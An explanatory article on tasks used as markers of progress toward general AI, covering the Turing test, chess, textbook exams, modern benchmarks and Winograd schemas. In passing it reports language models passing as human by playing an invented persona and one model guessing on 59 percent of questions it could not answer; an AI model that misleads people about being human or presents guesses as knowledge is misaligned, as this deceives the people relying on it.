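# Tasks used as markers of progress toward general AI: reading books, writing software and other tests

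## Why particular tasks came to stand for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers have never agreed on a test for it. Since the 1950s, they have instead treated a machine's success at certain individual tasks, called marker tasks, as a sign of progress toward AGI. The first was conversation, followed by chess. Later ones include understanding a book, writing working software, solving unfamiliar puzzles and proving theorems. Machines have since mastered several of these tasks, but the machine that mastered chess could do nothing else.

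Particular tasks came to stand for general intelligence because intelligence has no agreed definition, whereas anyone can check whether a program won a game or answered a question. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, Allen Newell (1983), one of the field's founders, wrote that AI proceeds largely by taking on one task after another, crudely at first and then with refinements, so that one could write its history as a geography of tasks. He also described a second, nearly independent dimension, consisting of the functions that any broad intellectual effort needs, such as representing a problem, recognising things and acquiring knowledge. People who treat a task as a marker of general intelligence are betting that it is so demanding that no program could do it without most of these functions.

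The British mathematician Alan Turing was the first to let a particular task stand for general intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a party game, because answering the question from the common use of the words would amount to an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit in another room and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before, which people can answer by counting the wrong guesses.

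In Turing's imitation game, the answers are typed so that looks and voices don't influence the interrogator, who can ask about almost any subject. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The answer to the sum comes after thirty seconds and is wrong, as a person's might be. Turing also compared the game to an oral exam, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

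### Necessary, sufficient or merely correlated

People who call a task a sign of general intelligence may mean that the task is necessary (a general system must be able to do it), sufficient (only a general system could do it), or correlated with generality (systems that do well at it tend to be more general than those that do badly).

A success bears on each claim differently, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the difference exact. Write G for "this system is generally intelligent" and T for "this system succeeds at the task". Seeing a success multiplies the odds of G by

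P(T | G) / P(T | not G)

If every generally intelligent system can do a task, failing it rules out general intelligence, but succeeding only removes one reason for doubt. If only generally intelligent systems can do it, a single success is enough to show general intelligence. If the task is merely correlated with general intelligence, success is evidence of it, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is until they have looked at how systems actually do the task. Most disputes about marker tasks are about how likely a system without general intelligence is to succeed by some other method.

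Turing treated playing the imitation game well as more or less sufficient to show that a machine could think, but not as necessary. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and that such a machine could fail the game. A man pretending to be a machine would also fail, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. But Turing wrote that nobody need worry about this objection if a machine did play the game well.

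### Chess

Chess is a good place to try out the three claims, because the result is old and nobody disputes it.

In 1958 Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, described chess as the intellectual game par excellence. They thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. The year before, Simon had forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page. Douglas Hofstadter went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He did not expect a program that could only play chess to beat everyone at it. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

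Computers took forty years, rather than the predicted ten, to beat the world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, and it won by search. A program of this kind generates every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each move, and so on, producing a branching tree of possible games. At some depth it stops and scores each final position with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up material, king safety, pawn structure and other factors. It then works backwards through the tree, taking the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where its opponent is, and uses the resulting scores to choose its move.

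The difficulty is the number of positions to examine. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six half-moves ahead means examining 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, positions. A trick called alpha-beta pruning, which Newell and Simon and several others found independently, reduces this number. Once the program has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it can ignore all the other replies to that move. If it looks at the best moves first, it examines fewer than 100,000 positions instead of 1.8 billion and still chooses an equally good move.

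Deep Blue combined this with a great deal of hardware and some chess knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* (Mani, 2021) lists its main ingredients: a single chip that searched chess positions, massive parallelism, a fast and a slow evaluation function, extensions that followed some lines deeper than others, and a database of grandmaster games. The machine examined well over 100 million positions a second. Its designers won the Fredkin Prize for the first program to beat a reigning world champion.

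Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not even play draughts, so strong chess was not sufficient for general intelligence. It had always been plausible that a machine without general intelligence could play chess well, but people had not seen how far specialised methods could go. Deep Blue's win was no evidence for or against the claim that chess ability is necessary for general intelligence, and a generally intelligent system ought to be able to learn decent chess. Whether chess skill correlates with other abilities depends on who or what is compared. It may well do so among people, but it does not among dedicated chess programs, which have no other abilities.

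Hofstadter had changed his mind a year before the match. In 1996, after an earlier version of Deep Blue took one game from Kasparov, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, attributed the success of chess programs partly to the game itself, because they rely on "the limited effective branching of the chess move tree", as quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki. Go is much harder for programs, with some 10^170 possible board configurations by Mani's figure. DeepMind's program AlphaGo nonetheless beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, using one neural network to evaluate positions and another to select moves. The method was new and had uses well beyond board games, but AlphaGo itself played only Go.

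Chess, reading printed characters and recognising speech all stopped counting as signs of intelligence once machines could do them reliably. This pattern is known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called it an "odd paradox", and an often-repeated quip defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Some see it as a bias that keeps a special place for humans. That seems unfair in the case of chess, because Hofstadter had predicted what kind of machine could win and revised his view of the game when the prediction failed. People still disagree about whether every later revision has been as honest.

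### Tasks with no shortcut

A natural test of general intelligence is a task that no narrow method can do. In the 1980s, researchers called a task AI-complete if they believed that only a system with general intelligence could do it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. Many scheduling, routing and logic problems are NP-complete, and theorists have proved that a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Erik Mueller applied the analogy directly in a 1987 dissertation on daydreaming, where he said that if you could solve one AI problem of this sort, you could solve all the others.

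The analogy between AI-complete and NP-complete problems is weaker than it sounds. Each NP-complete problem has a known method for converting other problems into it. Nobody had such methods for computer vision, translation, understanding natural language or coping with unexpected events, but people called these problems AI-complete. In 2012, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to define the term. He called a problem AI-complete if a human can solve it and every other AI problem can be efficiently converted into it. He proposed Turing's game as the defining case, which makes sense because an interrogator can type almost any problem into a conversation. For the other candidates, "AI-complete" expressed only a belief about their difficulty.

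Translation was thought to require general intelligence because a translator must understand the text, and understanding a text can draw on any knowledge of the world. Yet by 2021 Mani, reviewing a list of challenges that the AI researcher Raj Reddy had set in 1988, marked the "translating telephone" as mostly done, with phone apps in everyday use. Metaphors, slang and a doctor's spoken notes still caused trouble. The apps' success alone doesn't show whether ordinary translation never needed general intelligence or whether only the cases they still got wrong needed it.

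Intuitions about difficulty have misled researchers in another way. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because natural selection has had a very long time to perfect them, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because people are not very good at it. If that is right, the fact that people find a task hard is a poor reason to make it a marker. Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, criticized the choice of tasks, saying that early AI equated intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks the paradox describes which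 problems AI researchers find worth working on and does not predict which ones will turn out hard.

### The conversation game with today's models

Turing's game, now usually called the Turing test, lacks the obvious weakness of chess, since no one can search a tree of all conversations. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was only a prediction, though later readers often took it for the pass mark. The actual criterion was whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as in the version played with a man and a woman.

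Language models now do well on the Turing test. These are neural networks that learn to predict text by training on vast amounts of it, and can then answer questions and write. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges chat with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person, so judges would pick a perfect imitation about 50 percent of the time. After five-minute chats, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. When judges had fifteen minutes, they still picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of games, as Dolan (2026) reported in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

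Machines have met Turing's criterion for passing his test in typed conversation. The result is different for speech, which Turing deliberately left out. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified recorded dialogues correctly about 73 percent of the time.

The typed result is hard to read as a finding about general intelligence because of how the models achieved it. The winning prompt told them to play an introverted young person at home in internet slang. Without that character, Dolan reports, GPT-4.5 dropped to 36 percent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 percent and GPT-4o scored 21 percent. GPT-4o is vastly more capable, so the test was not ranking machines by what they can do. The judges mostly made small talk, and they took typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. They did not have to conduct anything like the oral exam Turing had in mind, so a more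 searching version of the game might still be a good marker.

One objection to the result is that it depended on the researchers' skill in writing the character. To address this, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described the experiment to the model and had it write its own instructions. They ran the game in Finnish, where they expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, but it passed. Of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges, and picked correctly in only 2 of them. Their outdated idea of what a machine could write helped the model pass. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game measures whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world, not how intelligent it is in general.

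Even the claim that imitating people correlates with intelligence looks weak. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, found that the ability to imitate people barely correlated with the usual measures of AI performance. Opinion is still split, and Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think language models passed the Turing test and therefore show signs of intelligence, people who think they passed but are not intelligent, and people who deny that they passed. The second group no longer treats passing the test as sufficient for intelligence, just as Hofstadter stopped treating chess as sufficient.

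### How researchers measure success now

Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. There is a good case that the Turing test measures how well a machine passes for human, but only a weak case that it measures intelligence. The same concern applies to every later marker task, most of which researchers have turned into benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. It often comes with a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same problems under stated conditions. Those conditions matter because "human" may mean a paid stranger with ten minutes or an expert with a week.

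Benchmarks become less useful through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them, and after that a new record means very little. Contamination, which is harder to spot, is the presence of test questions, answers or source texts in a model's training data. It is a real danger when that data includes much of the public internet. Contamination raises the bottom of the fraction above because it gives a system one more way to succeed without the ability in question, just as a student who has seen the answer key can get full marks without knowing the subject.

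A test score also depends on both the model and the set-up. In the Turing test, changing only the instructions raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 percent to 73 percent. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. If a novel is longer than the window, the model cannot take it in all at once, however well it reads. For longer jobs, people run a model as an agent, which uses tools in repeated steps. For example, it might run some code, read the output, change the code and run it again. The software around the model during a test, called the harness, controls what information the model receives and keeps, and what it can do.

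## Answering the questions at the end of a textbook chapter

Since the 1970s, AI researchers have wanted machines to answer the questions at the end of textbook chapters, which teachers use to check that students have understood the material. The answer to a physics problem is right or wrong, unlike a judge's verdict in Turing's game, and students' marks on the same questions provide a human baseline. The exercise also looked hard to fake, because many of the questions are about situations that the chapter doesn't describe, so a program would have to understand the chapter and apply it.

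In the first attempts, people read the chapter themselves and wrote out its contents by hand as production rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action. Herbert and Dorothea Simon tried this in the 1970s with a physics textbook. One rule might be that if you know an object's starting speed v₀, its acceleration a and the elapsed time t, you can calculate its final speed as v = v₀ + at. A program of this kind looks for a rule whose condition fits the quantities it already has, applies it, adds the result to those quantities, and repeats until it has the quantity it needs.

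Simon and Simon (1978), in *Individual differences in solving physics problems*, also studied how people answer such questions. They had an expert and a novice think aloud while solving simple problems about motion, and described the laws a student must learn and how the student must index those laws in memory to use them. *Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) then described two programs, one that solved problems as skilled people do and one that solved them as less skilled people do. The programs differed in how they selected a principle and how automatically they applied it, and they accounted well for the order in which people applied principles.

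By 1980, computers could solve some physics problems if a person read the questions for them. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues explain in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) that these early projects left out language because researchers believed that solving the problems was the main difficulty.

### Reddy's challenge and Feigenbaum's test

In his 1988 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Raj Reddy set out goals for the next thirty years. One was a system that acquires abilities for itself. According to Mani, such a system might read a first-year physics textbook and answer the questions on each chapter, or assemble an appliance after watching a mechanic do it. In 2003, Reddy restated the textbook challenge and set a pass mark of 80 to 90 percent.

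To reach a mark like that, a program has to turn sentences, equations and diagrams into an internal representation in which the m in a formula and "the mass of the block" in the text refer to the same thing. It has to store the laws so that it can find the right one later. It has to read each question and work out which quantities are given and which it needs to find. Then it has to choose principles and chain them together, which programs in 1980 could already do for some problems.

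Common sense was the main obstacle, because textbook authors write for people who already know how the everyday world works. Clark and colleagues cite a school exam question that asks what happens to the particles in a block of iron when the block melts. To answer that they move faster, a system needs the scientific fact that particles move faster at higher temperatures and the everyday fact that melting something means heating it. A knowledge engineer can encode a chapter's laws one by one, but the chapter doesn't list the everyday facts it relies on.

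In his 2003 paper *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Edward Feigenbaum also treated knowledge as the bottleneck. He pioneered expert systems, programs that use hand-encoded knowledge to match specialists in a narrow field. He wrote that Stanford's mathematicians were among the most powerful reasoners in the world, but that in a medical emergency he would want to be taken to the medical school, because the doctors there knew medicine.

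Feigenbaum proposed a variant of Turing's game that tests depth instead of breadth. The organisers pick three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a member of the US National Academies questions a computer and a fellow member without knowing which is which. The judge can pose problems and ask for explanations and theories, as one would with a colleague. The questions and answers can be in the field's jargon, so the computer doesn't need full command of ordinary English. The computer passes if one of the three judges can't reliably tell it from the human.

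This test is much more searching than the questions at the end of a chapter, since a judge can follow up on a weak answer. But like Turing's game, it has the flaw of rewarding a computer for being indistinguishable from a person. Feigenbaum noticed this himself, writing that a computer well beyond human level would be easy to spot because it would offer plausible theories that no human had yet reached.

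His second challenge was close to Reddy's, which he cited. People would encode a beginner's understanding of a field by hand, and a program would then build on it by reading more advanced texts. People could answer the program's questions and correct its misunderstandings, but their changes could make up no more than ten percent of the knowledge base. The program would eventually take Feigenbaum's test, after milestones of human-level performance at the end of a college major, a master's degree and a doctorate.

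### Project Halo

At about the same time, Project Halo tested how far a system could get with knowledge encoded entirely by hand. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded it through his company Vulcan. He wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences and explain its answers. For a six-month pilot, Vulcan hired three teams, led by the research institute SRI International, the German company Ontoprise and Cycorp. Cycorp was the company behind Cyc, a long-running effort to write down common sense as formal statements.

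Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The pages covered part of the syllabus for Advanced Placement (AP), a set of college-level courses and exams for American high-school students. Vulcan chose chemistry partly because the pages did not require the systems to understand diagrams, as physics would have. On SRI's team, four chemists condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page compendium of terms and laws, and knowledge engineers then turned the compendium into about 150 laws and 65 terms in a formal language.

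Vulcan then released 100 new exam questions, half of them multiple choice. The teams had two weeks to translate these by hand as well, and a committee checked that the translations did not reveal the answers. The systems so never had to read English, either in the chapter or in the exam. Three chemistry professors marked each answer for correctness and, separately, for the quality of its explanation.

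All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most of the professors' marks for correctness were above 40 percent, which was comparable to an AP score of 3 out of 5. The average human score was 2.82. On the multiple-choice questions, SRI and Ontoprise got about 70 percent and Cycorp a little over 50 percent. The systems got lower marks for their explanations, and some of Cycorp's were more than 16 pages long. All three would have scored well below Reddy's pass mark. Each team had spent about $10,000 per page, or some $700,000 for 70 pages.

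The failures tell us more than the totals do. One question gave the strength of phenol, a very weak acid, and asked for the pH of a very dilute solution, whether the value was acceptable and, if not, what had gone wrong. The usual shortcut estimates the concentration of hydrogen ions as

[H⁺] ≈ √(Kₐ × c)

where Kₐ measures the acid's strength and c is its concentration. With Kₐ = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and c = 10⁻⁵, the pH comes out at about 7.4, which is alkaline. Adding an acid can't make water alkaline. The shortcut has ignored the hydrogen ions that the water itself supplies, which matter when the acid is this weak and this dilute. All three systems did badly on the question, because it required them to reason about their own method of calculation. They also failed to explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 in front of it. They had the relevant knowledge, but no method for comparing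 two things.

Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of the others, but Cycorp couldn't show any measurable benefit from the extra knowledge. SRI's system did best on the 25 exam questions that went somewhat beyond the syllabus, some of which needed a little everyday knowledge. Four months may have been too short to connect the chemistry to the rest of Cyc, but a large store of everyday facts is evidently not enough if the system can't find the right one when it needs it. SRI's advantage seems to have come from its chemists. The organisers concluded that the textbook's explanations weren't sufficient for building such a system, and that an expert had to help put the knowledge into usable form.

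### Aristo

The Allen Institute for AI, which Paul Allen also founded, launched a project called Aristo in 2014 and gave it the questions in the examiners' original English. Most came from a large collection of school science questions from across the United States, and about a fifth came from the New York Regents science exams, which students take in 4th, 8th and 12th grade. In 2016 the best system scored 59.3 percent on the 8th-grade exam. In 2019 Aristo scored 91.6 percent on that exam and more than 83 percent on the 12th-grade exam, where guessing would give about 25 percent. The researchers also tested it on the exams from 2017 to 2019, which had not been available when the project began. It averaged 93.3 percent on the three 8th-grade papers, so it had not simply adapted to the older questions.

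These percentages cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the 8th-grade exam. Clark and colleagues left out diagrams because they were studying language and reasoning. They left out questions with written answers because these are complex and because all but 38 of the 482 such questions over 13 years involved a diagram.

Aristo combined eight separate programs, called solvers, each of which picked an answer in its own way. The simplest typed the question and each option into a search engine and chose the option with the best-matching sentence. Another used pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two phrases x and y occur together than they would by chance:

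PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

One solver chose the option whose phrases had the strongest average association with those in the question. Others linked facts into a graph connecting question and answer, or used rules about how an increase in one quantity raises or lowers another. The most powerful solvers used BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models. The researchers trained these models further on reading-comprehension and science questions, and also gave them sentences that a search had found for each question.

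Reddy (2019), in *Grand Challenges of AI*, broke down an early version of the result by method. Retrieval and word statistics alone, which do little more than match words, scored 58.1 percent on this part of a real school exam. Adding the reasoning solvers raised the score to 72.2 percent, and adding the language models raised it to 90.7 percent. Reddy illustrates the word matching with a question about what may cause infections, with "microorganisms" as one option. The text collection contained the sentence "Products contaminated with microorganisms may cause infection", so a program could get the mark without any further reasoning.

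Clark and colleagues ran several checks on whether the language models were doing the same thing in a more sophisticated way. A model trained on the answer options alone scored 38 percent, so it needed the questions for most of its marks. When they raised the number of options from four to eight, using wrong answers that Aristo was likely to pick, the score fell by only about 10 percent. They also tested particular skills with invented puzzles of a kind that Aristo had not trained on. It scored 94 percent on questions with "not" in them and 98 percent when it had to find the person who was, say, both big and blue. It scored 67 percent on pairs of questions where reversing one word should reverse the answer, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It scored 6 percent on simple counting, such as how many objects Daniel is holding after he picks up a football, drops it and gets the milk.

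This looks like real but rather patchy skill with language. Of 30 errors that the researchers examined, 17 occurred because the search had found no sentence supporting the right answer. Another 8 involved questions where looking things up doesn't help, such as one that describes an experiment with garlic and fungus and asks for the independent variable. Aristo was also asked roughly how long the Moon takes to go round the Earth. It found several sentences giving the time as 27.3 days, but chose 365 days instead of 30.

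Reddy announced in his 2019 talk that the challenge to show understanding of science textbooks by taking an exam had been "successfully demonstrated", but Clark and colleagues called Aristo a step towards the textbook challenge, not a full solution. They did not claim that it answered questions as a person would. They wrote that a machine that had fully understood a textbook should also be able to write long answers, design an experiment, discuss its reasoning and learn from an expert who corrects it. Mani also noted in 2021 that the result covered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

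Another reason to prefer the more cautious reading is that Aristo searched a large collection of text for help with each question, rather than being given a chapter to learn from. Its score therefore measures how well it could answer school science questions with access to that collection, whereas Reddy's original challenge was to learn a subject from one book.

### From school exams to Humanity's Last Exam

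Language models that came after Aristo could answer exam questions in many subjects without special training for each, so researchers wrote broader and harder exams. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44 percent. GPQA, released in 2023, contains science questions that experts wrote to be too hard for people outside their field, even with a search engine. Experts scored 65 percent, skilled people from other fields 34 percent and GPT-4 39 percent. Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, contains questions at the edge of expert knowledge, many of which require a written answer. At first, the best models scored below 10 percent.

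None of the three is still used to measure the best models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, removed GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of GPQA, from its main index because models had saturated it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it as a legacy test, together with Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam, then less than two years old, with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on HLE-Diamond in November, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

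Contamination can't fully explain such scores, but it worries testers enough that they have changed how they work. Over several revisions in 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index that relies on private questions or answers from 20 to 60 percent, to make the index harder to game.

A high exam score can also hide guessing, which a teacher would want to know about. An exam that takes no marks off for wrong answers does not discourage it. On a separate set of factual questions, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed 59 percent of the time when it didn't know the answer.

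Another question is whether a system that can answer the hard questions can also answer the easy ones. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised this about Aristo. Exams written for people leave out what everyone finds easy, such as simple counting. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests such skills with 544 questions that are simple for people, in groups of four closely related ones. In one example, a model has to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

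The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right in a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the related questions in a group, their average fell to 85.8 percent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Little of the gap that Davis described seems to remain for text, but models are still less reliable at reading the kind of diagrams that Halo and Aristo avoided.

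### Did the model learn it from the chapter?

Today's models could pass the test as Reddy worded it. Given a chapter of first-year physics, a model will answer most of the questions at the end. But it would probably answer most of them without the chapter, because it has trained on a great many physics textbooks, lecture notes and worked solutions. Reddy chose the task as a sign that a machine could acquire knowledge by reading. When he set it, no machine knew any physics that a person hadn't encoded, so a right answer would have shown that the machine had learned something from the page. A right answer no longer shows this, because models have trained on most of the public internet. That training can fairly be called a kind of reading, but it took vastly more text than any student reads, and it doesn't show what the model can do with one new chapter.

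The obvious control is to ask the questions twice, once without the chapter and once with it. If the scores are s₀ and s₁, the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved is

(s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

Scoring a model only on the questions it missed without the chapter is nearly useless for a familiar subject. If the model gets 19 of 20 questions right without the chapter, its score depends on the one remaining question and can only be 0 or 1.

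A useful experiment therefore needs a chapter whose contents the model can't already know. It could cover discoveries made after the model's training ended, though a strong model may work some of them out from older knowledge. The experimenters could instead alter a real chapter, for instance by making gravity fall off with the cube of distance rather than the square, so that answers from memory would differ from answers based on the chapter. But a sensible reader might take the change for a misprint. Inventing a whole subject, with its own laws and vocabulary, avoids both problems but takes much more work.

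The questions matter as much as the chapter. A program can find an answer by search if the text states it outright, as in many short tests that pair a passage with questions. Aristo's simplest solver worked this way. The questions should make the model combine several of the new laws in a situation that the chapter doesn't describe. The model should write out its answers, since a list of options gives hints, and it shouldn't have access to the web. People who are equally new to the subject should read the same chapter and take the same test, as a human baseline. The test is also worth repeating after the chapter has been cleared from the context window, because answering without the text shows more learning than answering with it.

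Garrett Tanzer and colleagues came close to this design in 2023, using a grammar book instead of a science chapter. The book describes Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Models given material from the book in their context windows could translate sentences to and from Kalamang, though less well than a person who had learned from the same material. In 2025, Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the book's grammar explanations and its translated example sentences separately, and found that nearly all of the benefit came from the examples. The models learned hardly anything from the explanations, which are the parts most like a textbook chapter. Both studies used models well behind today's best, so newer models may make better use of the explanations.

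GDP.pdf, a current test created by the company Surge AI, is closer to everyday work. Artificial Analysis added it to its index in September 2026. A model has to answer professional questions from 100 documents totaling 4,592 pages, combining evidence from text, tables, charts and footnotes. The test doesn't include a comparison run without the documents, so the score doesn't separate what a model read from what it already knew. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with 33.2 percent, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2 percent.

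Those scores are lower than Reddy's 80 to 90 percent, but the marking is much harsher. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria, about 13 per document, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. If a model met each criterion 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get credit for about a third of the tasks, since 0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34. With partial credit, the same answers might score above 90 percent.

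## Short reading tests: passage questions and ambiguous pronouns

Most reading tests for machines use much less text than a textbook chapter. Many use a single paragraph or sentence, so researchers can collect thousands of questions and mark the answers automatically. Machines matched people on two of these tests when most researchers would have said machines didn't understand text. One test involves working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other involves answering questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia.

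### The box in the pen

The idea that one sentence can test understanding comes from machine translation. In an influential 1949 memorandum, the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that looking at enough of the words around an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. The philosopher Bar-Hillel (1960) replied in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that this was true only for intelligent readers.

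In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and any reader sees at once that the box is in the enclosure. He claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. More text wouldn't help, because readers rely on knowing that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, which the text never mentions.

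Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone should give the machine this knowledge. He called that "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. Even a very large encyclopedia would leave things out, because people can infer an unlimited number of facts they have never memorised. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. He concluded that translation of human quality would need a human editor for the foreseeable future, even if such sentences were rare.

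Bar-Hillel claimed that the task requires knowledge of the world and that nobody could supply computers with that knowledge. Later researchers accepted the first claim and based a test on it.

### Winograd schemas

In his 1972 thesis, the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators. In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed using sentence pairs like this, which he called Winograd schemas, in place of Turing's game. He developed the Winograd Schema Challenge with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern.

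The best-known pair begins with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program has to identify what is too large, and the answer is the trophy. When "small" replaces "large", the answer becomes the suitcase.

Levesque designed the pairs so that word statistics would fail. A clue in the words that both sentences share would point to the same noun each time, so it would be right for one sentence and wrong for the other. The organisers planned to use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" would get 50 percent on average. The word that changes could also give away the answer, so the rules exclude pairs like the one in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast or so slow, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. "Large" and "small" don't favour trophies or suitcases in the same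 way, so it seemed that a program would need to know something about objects and containers.

Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, was right about the Winograd Schema Challenge. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), he wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the test would only inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that did nothing to solve the problem of understanding. Two months later, the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge with the right resources.

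For some years the test seemed too hard for machines. Researchers held it as a contest only once, in 2016. Six systems answered 60 pronoun questions in a qualifying round that used existing texts instead of matched pairs. The best system scored 58 percent (35 out of 60), which lucky guessing could easily achieve because most questions had two options. Most of the other teams had encoded only the knowledge that the published examples required, and their systems did no better than chance on new ones.

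### From chance to 90 percent

Language models made the difference. A model that predicts text can also say how probable a given sentence is, so Trinh and Le (2018) replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and let the model compare the results. In one version of the method, the score of a candidate c is

score(c) = P(words after c | words up to and including c)

For the trophy sentence, the program checks whether "is too large" is more probable after "because the trophy" or "because the suitcase", so nobody has to encode facts about size.

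This method scored about 64 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan reached 72.5 percent by further training BERT, one of the language models that Aristo used, on pronoun questions. In November a team using RoBERTa reached 90.1 percent. GPT-3 scored 88.3 percent the following year without special training for the task. People scored 92 percent in one study and 96.5 percent in another.

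In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) did not take their 90.1 percent result as proof of common sense. They suspected that people who write such questions unknowingly repeat patterns, and that models pick these patterns up. They paid online workers to write a much larger set of sentence pairs, then wrote a program to remove the easy ones.

The filter first uses RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. It then trains 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 sentences, to predict from the numbers alone whether the first or second option is right. Each classifier predicts the answers for the sentences outside its sample. If at least three quarters of the predictions for a sentence are correct, the sentence probably contains a pattern that reveals the answer. The filter removes the 500 such sentences with the highest share of correct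 predictions, then repeats the process until it finds fewer than 500 to remove.

The filter removed a sentence about a monkey who loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can answer correctly by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved. The filter left 12,282 of about 47,000 sentences. RoBERTa scored 79.1 percent on those, and people scored 94.0 percent.

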